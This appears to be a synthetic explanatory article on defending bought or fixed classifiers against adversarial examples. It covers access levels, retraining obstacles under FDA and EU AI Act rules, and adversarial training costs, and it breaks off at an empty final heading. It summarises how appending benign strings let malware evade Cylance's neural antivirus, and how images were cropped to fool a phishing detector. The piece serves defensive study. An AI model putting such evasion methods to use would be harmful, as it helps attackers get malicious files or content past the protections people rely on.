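# Defending a deployed classifier that cannot be retrained or certified

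## What a defender can see and change in a deployed classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the systems that read road signs for a car or look for nudity in uploaded photos. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, combines them with millions of stored numbers called weights, and computes a score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

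During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the network labels a large collection of examples well. After deployment, the weights are fixed and the network classifies inputs that nobody has labelled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks between these two stages. During training, an attacker may be able to tamper with the examples or the weights. After deployment, an attacker who wants a wrong answer usually has to manipulate the inputs.

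An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute them for neural networks. In later experiments with physical objects, black and white stickers on road signs caused a classifier to misidentify the signs, and printed eyeglass frames let a wearer evade face recognition or pass for another person.

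### How slight is slight

An exact claim about a defence must state how much the attacker may change the input. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the defence is claimed to withstand, and it has meaning only with a specified distance. The literature mostly uses two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

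CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour pictures. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers scale these to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models with ordinary ones, using the two customary budgets for this set, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, about 0.031, stays within the ℓ∞ budget. In ℓ2, the same change measures 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the budget of 0.5. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget allows some changes that the other rules out, so a defence that holds in one distance may fail in the other.

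Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across the inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can move every input by ε in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 weights of average absolute value 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score falls by about 0.96. If the other scores do not change, any label with a smaller margin than that flips, even though no colour value has moved more than 8 steps out of 255. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but an attacker can achieve much the same effect using their gradients, which are the rates at which the scores change as each input changes.

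Real attackers need not keep their changes to an image small. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. Cropping can change most of an image's pixels by large amounts, so a guarantee for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover it.

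### Five kinds of access

People usually describe access to a model as white-box or black-box, but papers differ on what white-box access includes. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, a white-box auditor has the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, a detector for sabotaged speech models, call a defence white-box only if it has both the data and the model's internals, and grey-box if it has the internals alone. Here, white-box access means being able to read the weights and compute gradients, and black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read the answers. Neither term implies permission to change anything.

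Five questions establish what a defender can see and change. Can the defender read the weights? Can the defender change them and deploy the changed version? Does the defender hold the training data? Does the classifier return only a label or a full set of scores? Who keeps the log of past queries, where an attacker's trial and error would show up? The usual answers depend on the defender's role.

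| | Builder | Host | Customer of an online service | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Yes | Holds the files; the contract decides whether it may open them | No | Usually no |
| Change the weights | Yes, in principle | Not without the builder | No; sometimes may train an add-on | No |
| Training data | Usually | No | No | Typically no, even with the weights in hand |
| Outputs | Full scores | Whatever the model returns | Whatever the interface returns: scores, coarse grades or a label | Often the label only |
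| Log of past queries | Only if it also runs the service | Depends on its terms | Its own queries, and which user caused each | Its own test queries |

These positions are typical, but contracts can change what a person is able to see or change. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report that recent audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on queries, and they argue that auditors should have access to weights and training records.

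The customer's column varies the most. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an image-moderation classifier named Rekognition, which attaches a confidence between 0 and 100 to each label, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Unless the customer sets a different threshold, the service leaves out every label below 50. If an attacker altered a violent picture so that its confidence for violence fell from 90 to 45, a customer on the default setting would get no violence label and would not see that the score was close to the threshold. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, its rival service returns one of five grades, such as "UNLIKELY" or "POSSIBLE", which give the customer more information than a label alone but much less than a numerical score.

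Defences differ in which classifier outputs they need. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides the suspicious words in a text and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes, which requires numerical scores. A five-grade scale would hide any change that stayed within one grade. Wang and colleagues use only the label, but they address a different threat, backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a hidden trigger.

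A defender who cannot change a classifier's weights can sometimes still change how it behaves. AWS's *Creating and using adapters* describes adapters as components that a customer can train on its own labelled images and attach to the Rekognition model, which leaves the vendor's weights unchanged. AWS offers them to improve accuracy on a customer's own kind of image and does not promise that they protect against attacks.

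The people who could act on a query log often cannot see it. When a firm sells a model through AWS's marketplace, the model runs inside the buyer's account. According to AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, the buyer cannot access the model files and the seller cannot access the buyer's data. Microsoft likewise does not give other firms the inputs and outputs of the models it hosts for them. The firm able to retrain a model may therefore never see an attack on a customer who cannot retrain it.

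Hosts also vary in what data they store. In *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft promises not to store input text or images in its moderation model during detection, and not to train on them. This is not a promise to keep no logs, because the same document says that Microsoft stores and processes some data to monitor for misuse.

### Unable to change, able to read

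Of the five distinctions, people most often overlook the one between changing a model and reading it. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a defender who can read the model but not change it. Their examples are a car's vision system, a content-moderation service and a face- or voice-recognition gate. In each case, the model is fixed at deployment and cannot be retrained, but the defender owns it and can read every weight, even where outside users see only its answers.

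Some defenders can read all of a classifier's weights but cannot change the deployed model. They can copy the file and edit the copy, but they lack the permission, money or time to put it into service. They can still do anything that requires only reading the weights, such as computing gradients, attacking their own model to find its weak spots, and inspecting the network's internal signals as an input passes through. A customer who sees only labels can do none of these directly, so the two defenders face quite different problems even though both could be said to be unable to "touch the model".

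### A platform that bought its classifier

The running example is a platform that receives 1,000,000 images a day and screens each with an image classifier bought from a vendor. Of these images, 100 are adversarial, meaning that they break the platform's rules and their uploaders have altered them so that the classifier passes them but a person would still recognise what they show. The figure of 100 is an assumption, chosen to make attacks rare. The daily volume is realistic enough. CoStar, a property-data company that uses Amazon Rekognition, reports on AWS's site that it screens uploads automatically and that its platform takes in more than 150,000 images a day.

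The platform cannot read or change the classifier's weights, and it does not have the vendor's training data. It does receive the classifier's scores and a million new images a day. It also has a record of every upload and the account behind it, which the vendor lacks.

### Keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run a set of attacks and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. Other attacks might succeed on some of those inputs, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its ordinarily trained model labels 94.78% of unmodified images correctly and 0.0% under attack. For the top entry, the figures are 93.68%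 and 73.71%.

Robust accuracy has to be reported with its perturbation budget. It averages 53.44% across the 98 hardened models that Bunzel lists at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 76.36% across 20 at ℓ2 0.5. The two groups contain different models, so the gap is not purely due to the budget, but Bunzel also treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

Detectors accept or reject an input without changing its label, and measuring them takes two other figures. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks rejected, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs rejected. Accuracy would be useless because a detector that accepted everything would be correct on about 99.99% of the platform's images. At an FPR of 1%, the platform would reject 9,999 harmless images a day.

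All these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place, and published defences have a poor record against such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper that got past ten detectors and another that got past thirteen defences of various kinds. The leaderboard has smaller cases. One entry's score fell from 71.28% on the standard battery to 64.20% when somebody added attacks carried over from the model it was based on, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

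Hiding whether a model has been hardened can still make attacks less effective. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks across 181 models. In each attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model, then sends them to the real one. The attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both hardened or both ordinary. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, an ordinary substitute cut accuracy by about 49 points more than the best hardened one. Against hardened targets, the advantage of matching was as small as 4.6 points.

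But the defender cannot count on the defence staying secret. A leak cannot be undone, and a defender whose model is fixed can change little in response. It is therefore sensible to measure a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and to treat any secrecy as a bonus. An attacker who knows the defence may still be unable to read the model's weights. For example, an uploader may know that the platform blurs every image before classifying it, yet have no access beyond uploading images.

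### The claim under test

Papers on detectors often justify detection by the defender's limited access to the classifier. Zhu and colleagues observe that commercial services keep their parameters proprietary and that robust training is expensive, and they offer a detector as a lightweight alternative. Zhang and colleagues assume the classifier cannot be retrained. They also set aside the two leading forms of certification (mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters a prediction), because one needs hundreds to thousands of model runs per input and the other needs a specially built network. Neither group claims that detection is the only option left, but readers could easily conclude that from such introductions.

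1. The defender of a deployed classifier lacks its weights or its training data.
2. Retraining for robustness needs both.
3. Certification needs the weights, or a model that somebody trained specially for the purpose.
4. Therefore only detection remains.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that retraining, certification and detection are the only defences. Fenaux and colleagues list another, which is to clean the input before it reaches the classifier. The "or" in the first premise is also a problem, because a defender who lacks the data may still hold the weights, and the third premise gives no reason to rule out certification for that defender.

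## Why a defender often cannot change the model

To retrain a deployed classifier, a defender needs its weights, suitable data, a way to deliver the new version wherever the classifier runs and, in some industries, a regulator's permission. A defender may lack any of these. Some obstacles are physical, since nobody can retrain on a dataset that no longer exists or update a device that nobody can reach. Others are legal, and several are only a matter of cost. Cost stops being an obstacle once attacks do enough damage to justify the expense, so it is weaker support for the claim that detection is the only option left.

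### A classifier that belongs to its vendor

In July 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malicious programs past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. They found that certain text strings, which they linked to a particular game, had a large effect on the score. Appending those strings to malicious files got most of them past the product without changing what the programs did when they ran.

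According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. The project took about a week, including the blog post. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Even at 50%, an attacker who prepares three different files has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through, if successes are independent.

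This attack, like the cropped images on phishing pages, falls outside the usual perturbation budgets, because the attacker leaves every original byte of the file in place and can add as many new ones as needed.

Only the vendor could repair the classifier. BlackBerry (2019) describes three changes the vendor made. It added controls against tampering to the parser, the program that extracts measurable features from a file and passes them to the model. It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The last two changes altered the model, but the first works on the input before the model scores it, so the vendor chose to put part of the repair in front of the classifier even though it had full power to retrain.

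Customers had fewer options. CERT/CC advised them to install the patch and add detection at another point on a file's route, such as an email server, a web proxy or a network monitor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directed users to the same patch and workarounds in its alert *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). A company can set up a second scanner on its mail server without help from the antivirus vendor or access to the model's weights.

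The vendor, Cylance, told the coordinators at CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the classifier by manipulating the remaining features. It based this on how easily attackers had fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more. CERT/CC's caution seems the better guide for a customer, since Cylance had shown only that it could block one known method.

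Customers who use a vendor's model through an online service cannot edit it because they have no copy of the weights. Cylance's customers had the software on their own computers, but to change the model they would have had to take apart a commercial product, probably in breach of its licence, and then retrain the model without the files Cylance had trained it on.

### Devices that the fix does not reach

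A vendor that has retrained its model still has to deliver it to customers. BlackBerry first fixed the scoring that ran on its own servers, and said that new software for customers' computers would follow within days. According to CERT/CC, the automatic patch came on 21 July, three days after the researchers published, and products that had connected to Cylance's services since then should have received it. In its first statement, quoted by Packt Hub, the vendor promised the fix to customers "running current versions".

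Computers that stayed offline kept the old classifier, and under the terms of Cylance's first promise, those running an outdated version did too. Three days is quick for a software vendor, but according to SecurityWeek the researchers published before Cylance had a chance to prepare a patch, so every customer was exposed for those three days and had to rely on other defences.

If a device cannot connect to a network, someone has to visit it to update the model. Most other devices can be updated remotely, but the owner has to upgrade old software, test it and perhaps interrupt operations while it installs. A filter on a shared route avoids some of this work. For example, one scanner on a company's mail server checks the attachments sent to every computer behind it, including those that never received the vendor's patch, but it does not check files that arrive on a memory stick.

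### Training data that is missing or deleted

People who use a ready-made classifier often cannot get its training data. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2024) gives this as a reason why users struggle to make such models robust, since the usual methods need plenty of that data. When a vendor withholds the data, the obstacle is commercial, and the vendor could remove it.

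Privacy law can create a harder obstacle by requiring the developer itself to destroy data. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sometimes lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as records of health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in an AI system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and they may not pass it to anyone else.

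Suppose a vendor used photographs labelled by ethnic origin to even out a face recogniser's error rates, then deleted them as the regulation requires. If the vendor retrains the recogniser a year later to resist adversarial examples, the old bias could return, and the vendor no longer has the photographs it used to check for it. It may be able to collect new ones under the same conditions, but that takes time and money. A customer who wanted to retrain the recogniser could never have received the originals.

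But a defender who has the weights can retrain on other data. Starting with only the category names, Choi and colleagues used an image generator to produce a few pictures for each task. They then used these pictures to fine-tune (further train) both the classifier and a second model that cleans its inputs.

Substitute data has its own drawbacks. An earlier method fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on adversarial examples made from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. When Choi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on other kinds of images, its accuracy on unaltered images had often fallen, and it had gained little robustness on sets that looked very different from ImageNet.

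The platform in the running example, by contrast, could build a training set by paying people to label some of its daily uploads, but it cannot retrain the model because it does not have the weights.

### Inputs that only the old version got right

A new version of a classifier can be better on average and still fail on inputs that the old version classified correctly. Researchers call each such failure a negative flip. The accuracies of the two versions limit how common negative flips can be. If the old version is right on a share *a* of inputs and the new one on a share *b*, the share of negative flips is at least *a* − *b*, or zero if the new version is more accurate. It is at most 1 − *b*, because the new version gets every one of these inputs wrong.

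On the RobustBench leaderboard, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model labels 94.78% of unmodified images correctly, and the top hardened model labels 93.68% correctly. Replacing the first with the second would lower accuracy by 1.10 points, but the share of images that went from right to wrong would be between 1.10% and 6.32%, because newly corrected images could offset some of the new mistakes. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is between 110 and 632 new mistakes.

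At the same rates, the platform would see between 11,000 and 63,200 newly misclassified images a day. CIFAR-10 is a much simpler task than moderation, so these numbers only illustrate the scale, but they show why a user may notice an update that barely changes average accuracy.

Robustness can regress in the same way. One of the leaderboard's entries withstands attack on 64.20% of images and the top model on 73.71%. Switching to the top model raises robustness by 9.51 points overall, but the new model could still fail under attack on images that the old one protected. These figures alone allow that for up to 26.29% of all images. An attacker who keeps failed attempts could resend them after an update and see which ones now work.

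Updating a model can also disrupt systems that depend on it. If the platform blocks every picture that scores above 80 for violence, it set that threshold using the old version's scores, and retraining may shift them. The Cylance repair carried a related risk. CERT/CC says that the strings had gained their influence partly through a design Cylance had adopted for white-listing (letting known harmless programs through). A repair that weakens such a feature could cause the product to block harmless programs again. BlackBerry's account gives no figures on this.

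Updating a model can introduce new errors, but a defender who controls the update can run both versions side by side on recent inputs, count the inputs that only the new version gets wrong, and postpone the switch until that number is acceptable. A vendor's customer may not be able to do this because the vendor decides when to update. Cylance, for example, installed its patch silently.

### Approval for medical devices in the United States

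The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and software that looks for tumours in scans can count as one. Most such software reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can change which scans the software flags, so it may well require a new submission.

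The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes makes an exception for a change that strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Retraining for robustness will rarely qualify for it, because retraining usually also changes some answers on ordinary scans.

Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers seek permission for changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

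A manufacturer could therefore write regular adversarial training into its plan, along with a limit on how far accuracy on ordinary scans may fall. But it has to anticipate the changes it will need. A plan that covers only retraining on scans from additional hospitals would not cover a hurried response to a new attack. A hospital also cannot use the plan to retrain the software itself, because the plan authorizes only changes by the manufacturer.

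### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act allows high-risk systems only if they meet a set of requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and remote biometric identification. Screening uploads against a platform's own rules is not on the list, so the requirements would not ordinarily stop the platform in the running example from changing its classifier, though they matter more to a bank or an employer.

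Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). Its protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not require adversarial training. Because it names detection, a provider could argue that a well-tested detector meets part of the duty.

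A deployer can take on this duty by changing the system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's obligations, if the system remains high-risk. The definition of substantial modification in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* covers only changes that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment. This assessment is the Act's form of product approval, and providers carry it out themselves for some systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* adds that a change which may affect compliance makes the system a new one that needs a new assessment.

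A bank might buy a credit-scoring classifier and retrain it because applicants have learned which details to alter. If the vendor had planned for such retraining and assessed it beforehand, the bank would have a good case that it had made no substantial modification. Otherwise its case would be weak, because the EU AI Act requires accuracy and robustness, and retraining affects both. The exact boundary is unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

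A defense that leaves the weights unchanged may still trigger the rule. The definition refers to a change to the AI system, which includes more than the model, and the Service Desk's text of the recital gives a change of software architecture as an example. A filter that rewrites every application before the classifier scores it could arguably be such a change. It seems easier to argue that a detector that only sends suspicious applications to a human reviewer is not one, though the Act does not settle either case.

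The July 2026 amendment gives some help to a deployer who becomes a provider. Under the European Union's new wording of Article 25, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. National authorities can fine a provider that refuses. The deployer still gets no general right to the weights or the training data, and the article still protects trade secrets.

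Neither Article 15 nor Article 25 applies yet. The European Union has postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among these products. Until then, medical devices must meet the EU's existing device rules.

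The European Union's transition rules favour leaving old models unchanged. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date remains exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules mention design but not retraining, so it is uncertain whether new weights in an otherwise identical system would end the exemption. A bank can retrain its classifier in early 2027 without risking the exemption, but retraining in 2028 might make it subject to the full rules.

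For a company that can afford the assessment, these approval rules make changing the model slower and more expensive. They prevent the change only if the assessment fails or the company cannot get the information needed to complete it.

### Defenders who can change the model

Many defenders face none of these obstacles. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, edit and deploy these models, subject to their licences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of defences against backdoors, describes developers who fine-tune pre-trained models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

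Nearly 60% of the 183 backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training. The review describes this as the position of an end user who took no part in training but can analyse and modify the finished model. Backdoor researchers therefore often assume a defender with more power than the one in the first premise, who may not have the weights. The figure counts research papers, not companies in either position, and a backdoor is a different threat from an adversarial example.

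Some vendors of closed services let customers train add-ons, which can partly substitute for retraining the model. AWS, for example, offers adapters for its image-moderation service. If the platform's vendor sold something similar, the platform could correctly label the altered pictures that its human reviewers catch and include them in the add-on's training data. It would have to test whether this helped against new attacks.

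Vendors can also retrain models for their customers. BlackBerry said in 2019 that it was on its sixth generation of models and that such models need periodic retraining. Cylance's three-day response shows that a vendor can quickly change a classifier that its customers cannot.

A vendor can respond quickly only if it knows about the attack, and Cylance found out because the researchers published it. An uploader who gets past the platform's classifier has good reason to keep the method secret, so the vendor may not learn of it until someone at the platform notices the altered images and reports them.

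## What retraining for robustness requires

The second premise of the claim that only detection remains is that retraining for robustness needs both the weights and the training data. Similar statements are common in the literature. For example, *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) calls adversarial training resource-intensive and often impractical for a defender with limited access to the data or the model.

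In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples that the training program generates against it as it learns. The program must be able to change the model's weights. But this need not be the model already in service, and the examples need not come from the vendor, so the premise that the classifier cannot be retrained is at best partly true.

### One training step

A training program measures mistakes with a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower score. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal, which is to reduce the loss on the worst version of each example within the perturbation budget:

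minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In their CIFAR-10 run, each colour value could move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps of 2. If a colour value in a picture is 100, for example, it can move anywhere from 92 to 108. The program starts from a random point in that range, say 103. It computes the gradient of the loss, finds that raising the value would raise the loss, and moves the value to 105. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way,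 the next steps take the value to 107 and then 109, which is out of range, so the program sets it back to 108. The program updates all 3,072 values in the picture this way at once.

After the seventh step, the program computes how the loss on the altered picture depends on the weights, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The altered picture keeps the original's correct label. Because the adjustment changes the model, the program has to attack the picture again the next time it comes up.

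Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached much the same loss every time, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not a certificate, that PGD comes close to the worst case.

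The resulting model correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

### What the inner attack costs

Each step of the attack requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Updating the weights requires another pair of passes, which takes about as long. Ordinary training needs only the pair for the weight update, so training with a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as long. With K = 10, a training run that would have taken one day takes about eleven.

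Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, compared training times on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418, 6.9 times as long and somewhat less than the factor of 8 that the rule predicts. They then removed nearly all of the extra time. Their program computes the gradients for the image and the weights in one backward pass and updates both at once. It repeats each batch several times in a row to let the attack build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the model withstood a strong PGD attack on 46.33% of images, compared with 45.53% for the seven-step method.

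Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained models against a single-step attack, which researchers had dismissed as too weak, but started the attack from a random point. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Combined with general techniques for speeding up training, it produced a CIFAR-10 model with 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes. With a seven-step attack, the same techniques gave 50.69%, between four and five points more, but took 69 minutes.

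One-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 0.00%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose to 86.05%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent it at larger budgets.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to training attacks with a fixed step size. One of their failed models, trained at 8/255, resisted one-step changes of 6/255 but often failed on changes of 2/255 in the same direction. It had learned to handle the inputs that the training attack produced, but little between those and the original inputs. To prevent this, they vary the step size during training according to how sharply the loss curves, which adds almost no computation.

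The difference matters most outside the usual test sets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, two earlier fast training methods kept less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA kept 35.54%. A hospital supplier could therefore ship a model with a good test score and almost no robustness if it used a fast method proven on CIFAR-10 and checked the model only with the one-step attack used in training.

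### Why robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Its main example has two classes, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of the first class scatter around a list θ (here a class centre, not the weights) whose entries have a typical size of 1, and those of the second class around −θ. The noise on each number is large, with a standard deviation of a small constant times d^(1/4).

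One labelled example is enough for an accurate classifier. The defender can use the example as the weights, with its signs reversed if it came from the second class, and label new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. Each of the d numbers contributes about 1 on average towards the right answer, for a total of about d. The noise mostly cancels out, so the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

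But an attacker can still lower any weighted sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights copied from one noisy example have a typical size of about d^(1/4), so the attacker can lower the sum by about ε × d × d^(1/4). This exceeds d and flips the label once ε is larger than about 1/d^(1/4), which is very small when d is large.

Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the attacker's gain shrinks with it. To keep the gain below d, the defender needs n to be at least about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is nearly optimal, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm produces a classifier that does little better than random guessing under attack.

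For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Under this formula, the larger picture requires about seven times as many examples at the same ε, although one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

The result for two clouds of random noise may not hold for photographs, because it depends on the kind of data. In a second example by Schmidt and colleagues, every number is either +1 or −1, much like the pixels of a black-and-white scan. Rounding each input to the nearest permitted value removes small changes, and a robust classifier then needs no more data than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, however, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It had enough capacity to be robust on the training images, but there were too few of them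 for that robustness to extend to new images.

### Scale and the standings in 2026

Model size matters as well as data. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD could give every input the same label, even though the same network was accurate after ordinary training.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to results from many image models and found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That figure averages over random noise, masks and image corruptions, none of which involves searching for the model's weak points, so it doesn't show that buying a bigger model would protect against an attacker who searches for them. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested a standard vision model after large-scale ordinary training.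 It labelled 97.88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

The strength of the attack used in training also limits how robust a text classifier becomes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained spam classifiers of several sizes, aiming to cut the success rate of a strong gradient-guided attack to 10% while keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting level. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, to keep total compute similar, because each round takes more compute in a larger model. When the training used a weaker attack instead, no model reached the target.

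The best image results combine large networks with enormous amounts of data. The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each of the 50,000 images in the original training set. The top entry for CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 categories, used 50 million.

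| Test set and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attacks behind the robust figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack; no known attack does better |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | AutoAttack and a later attack |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack only |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack only |

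The scores in the last two rows are less reliable than those in the first two. They come from Bunzel and describe models with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the add-on cut this to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. RobustBench also lists a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The scores in the last two rows might drop in the same way.

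These rankings have barely changed for two years. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard in July 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same leaders on both CIFAR sets. So even a defender with full access and a very large budget can expect the classifier to get about a quarter of images wrong on an easy task when an attacker makes small changes to them, and more than half when there are 100 categories.

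### The price on ordinary inputs

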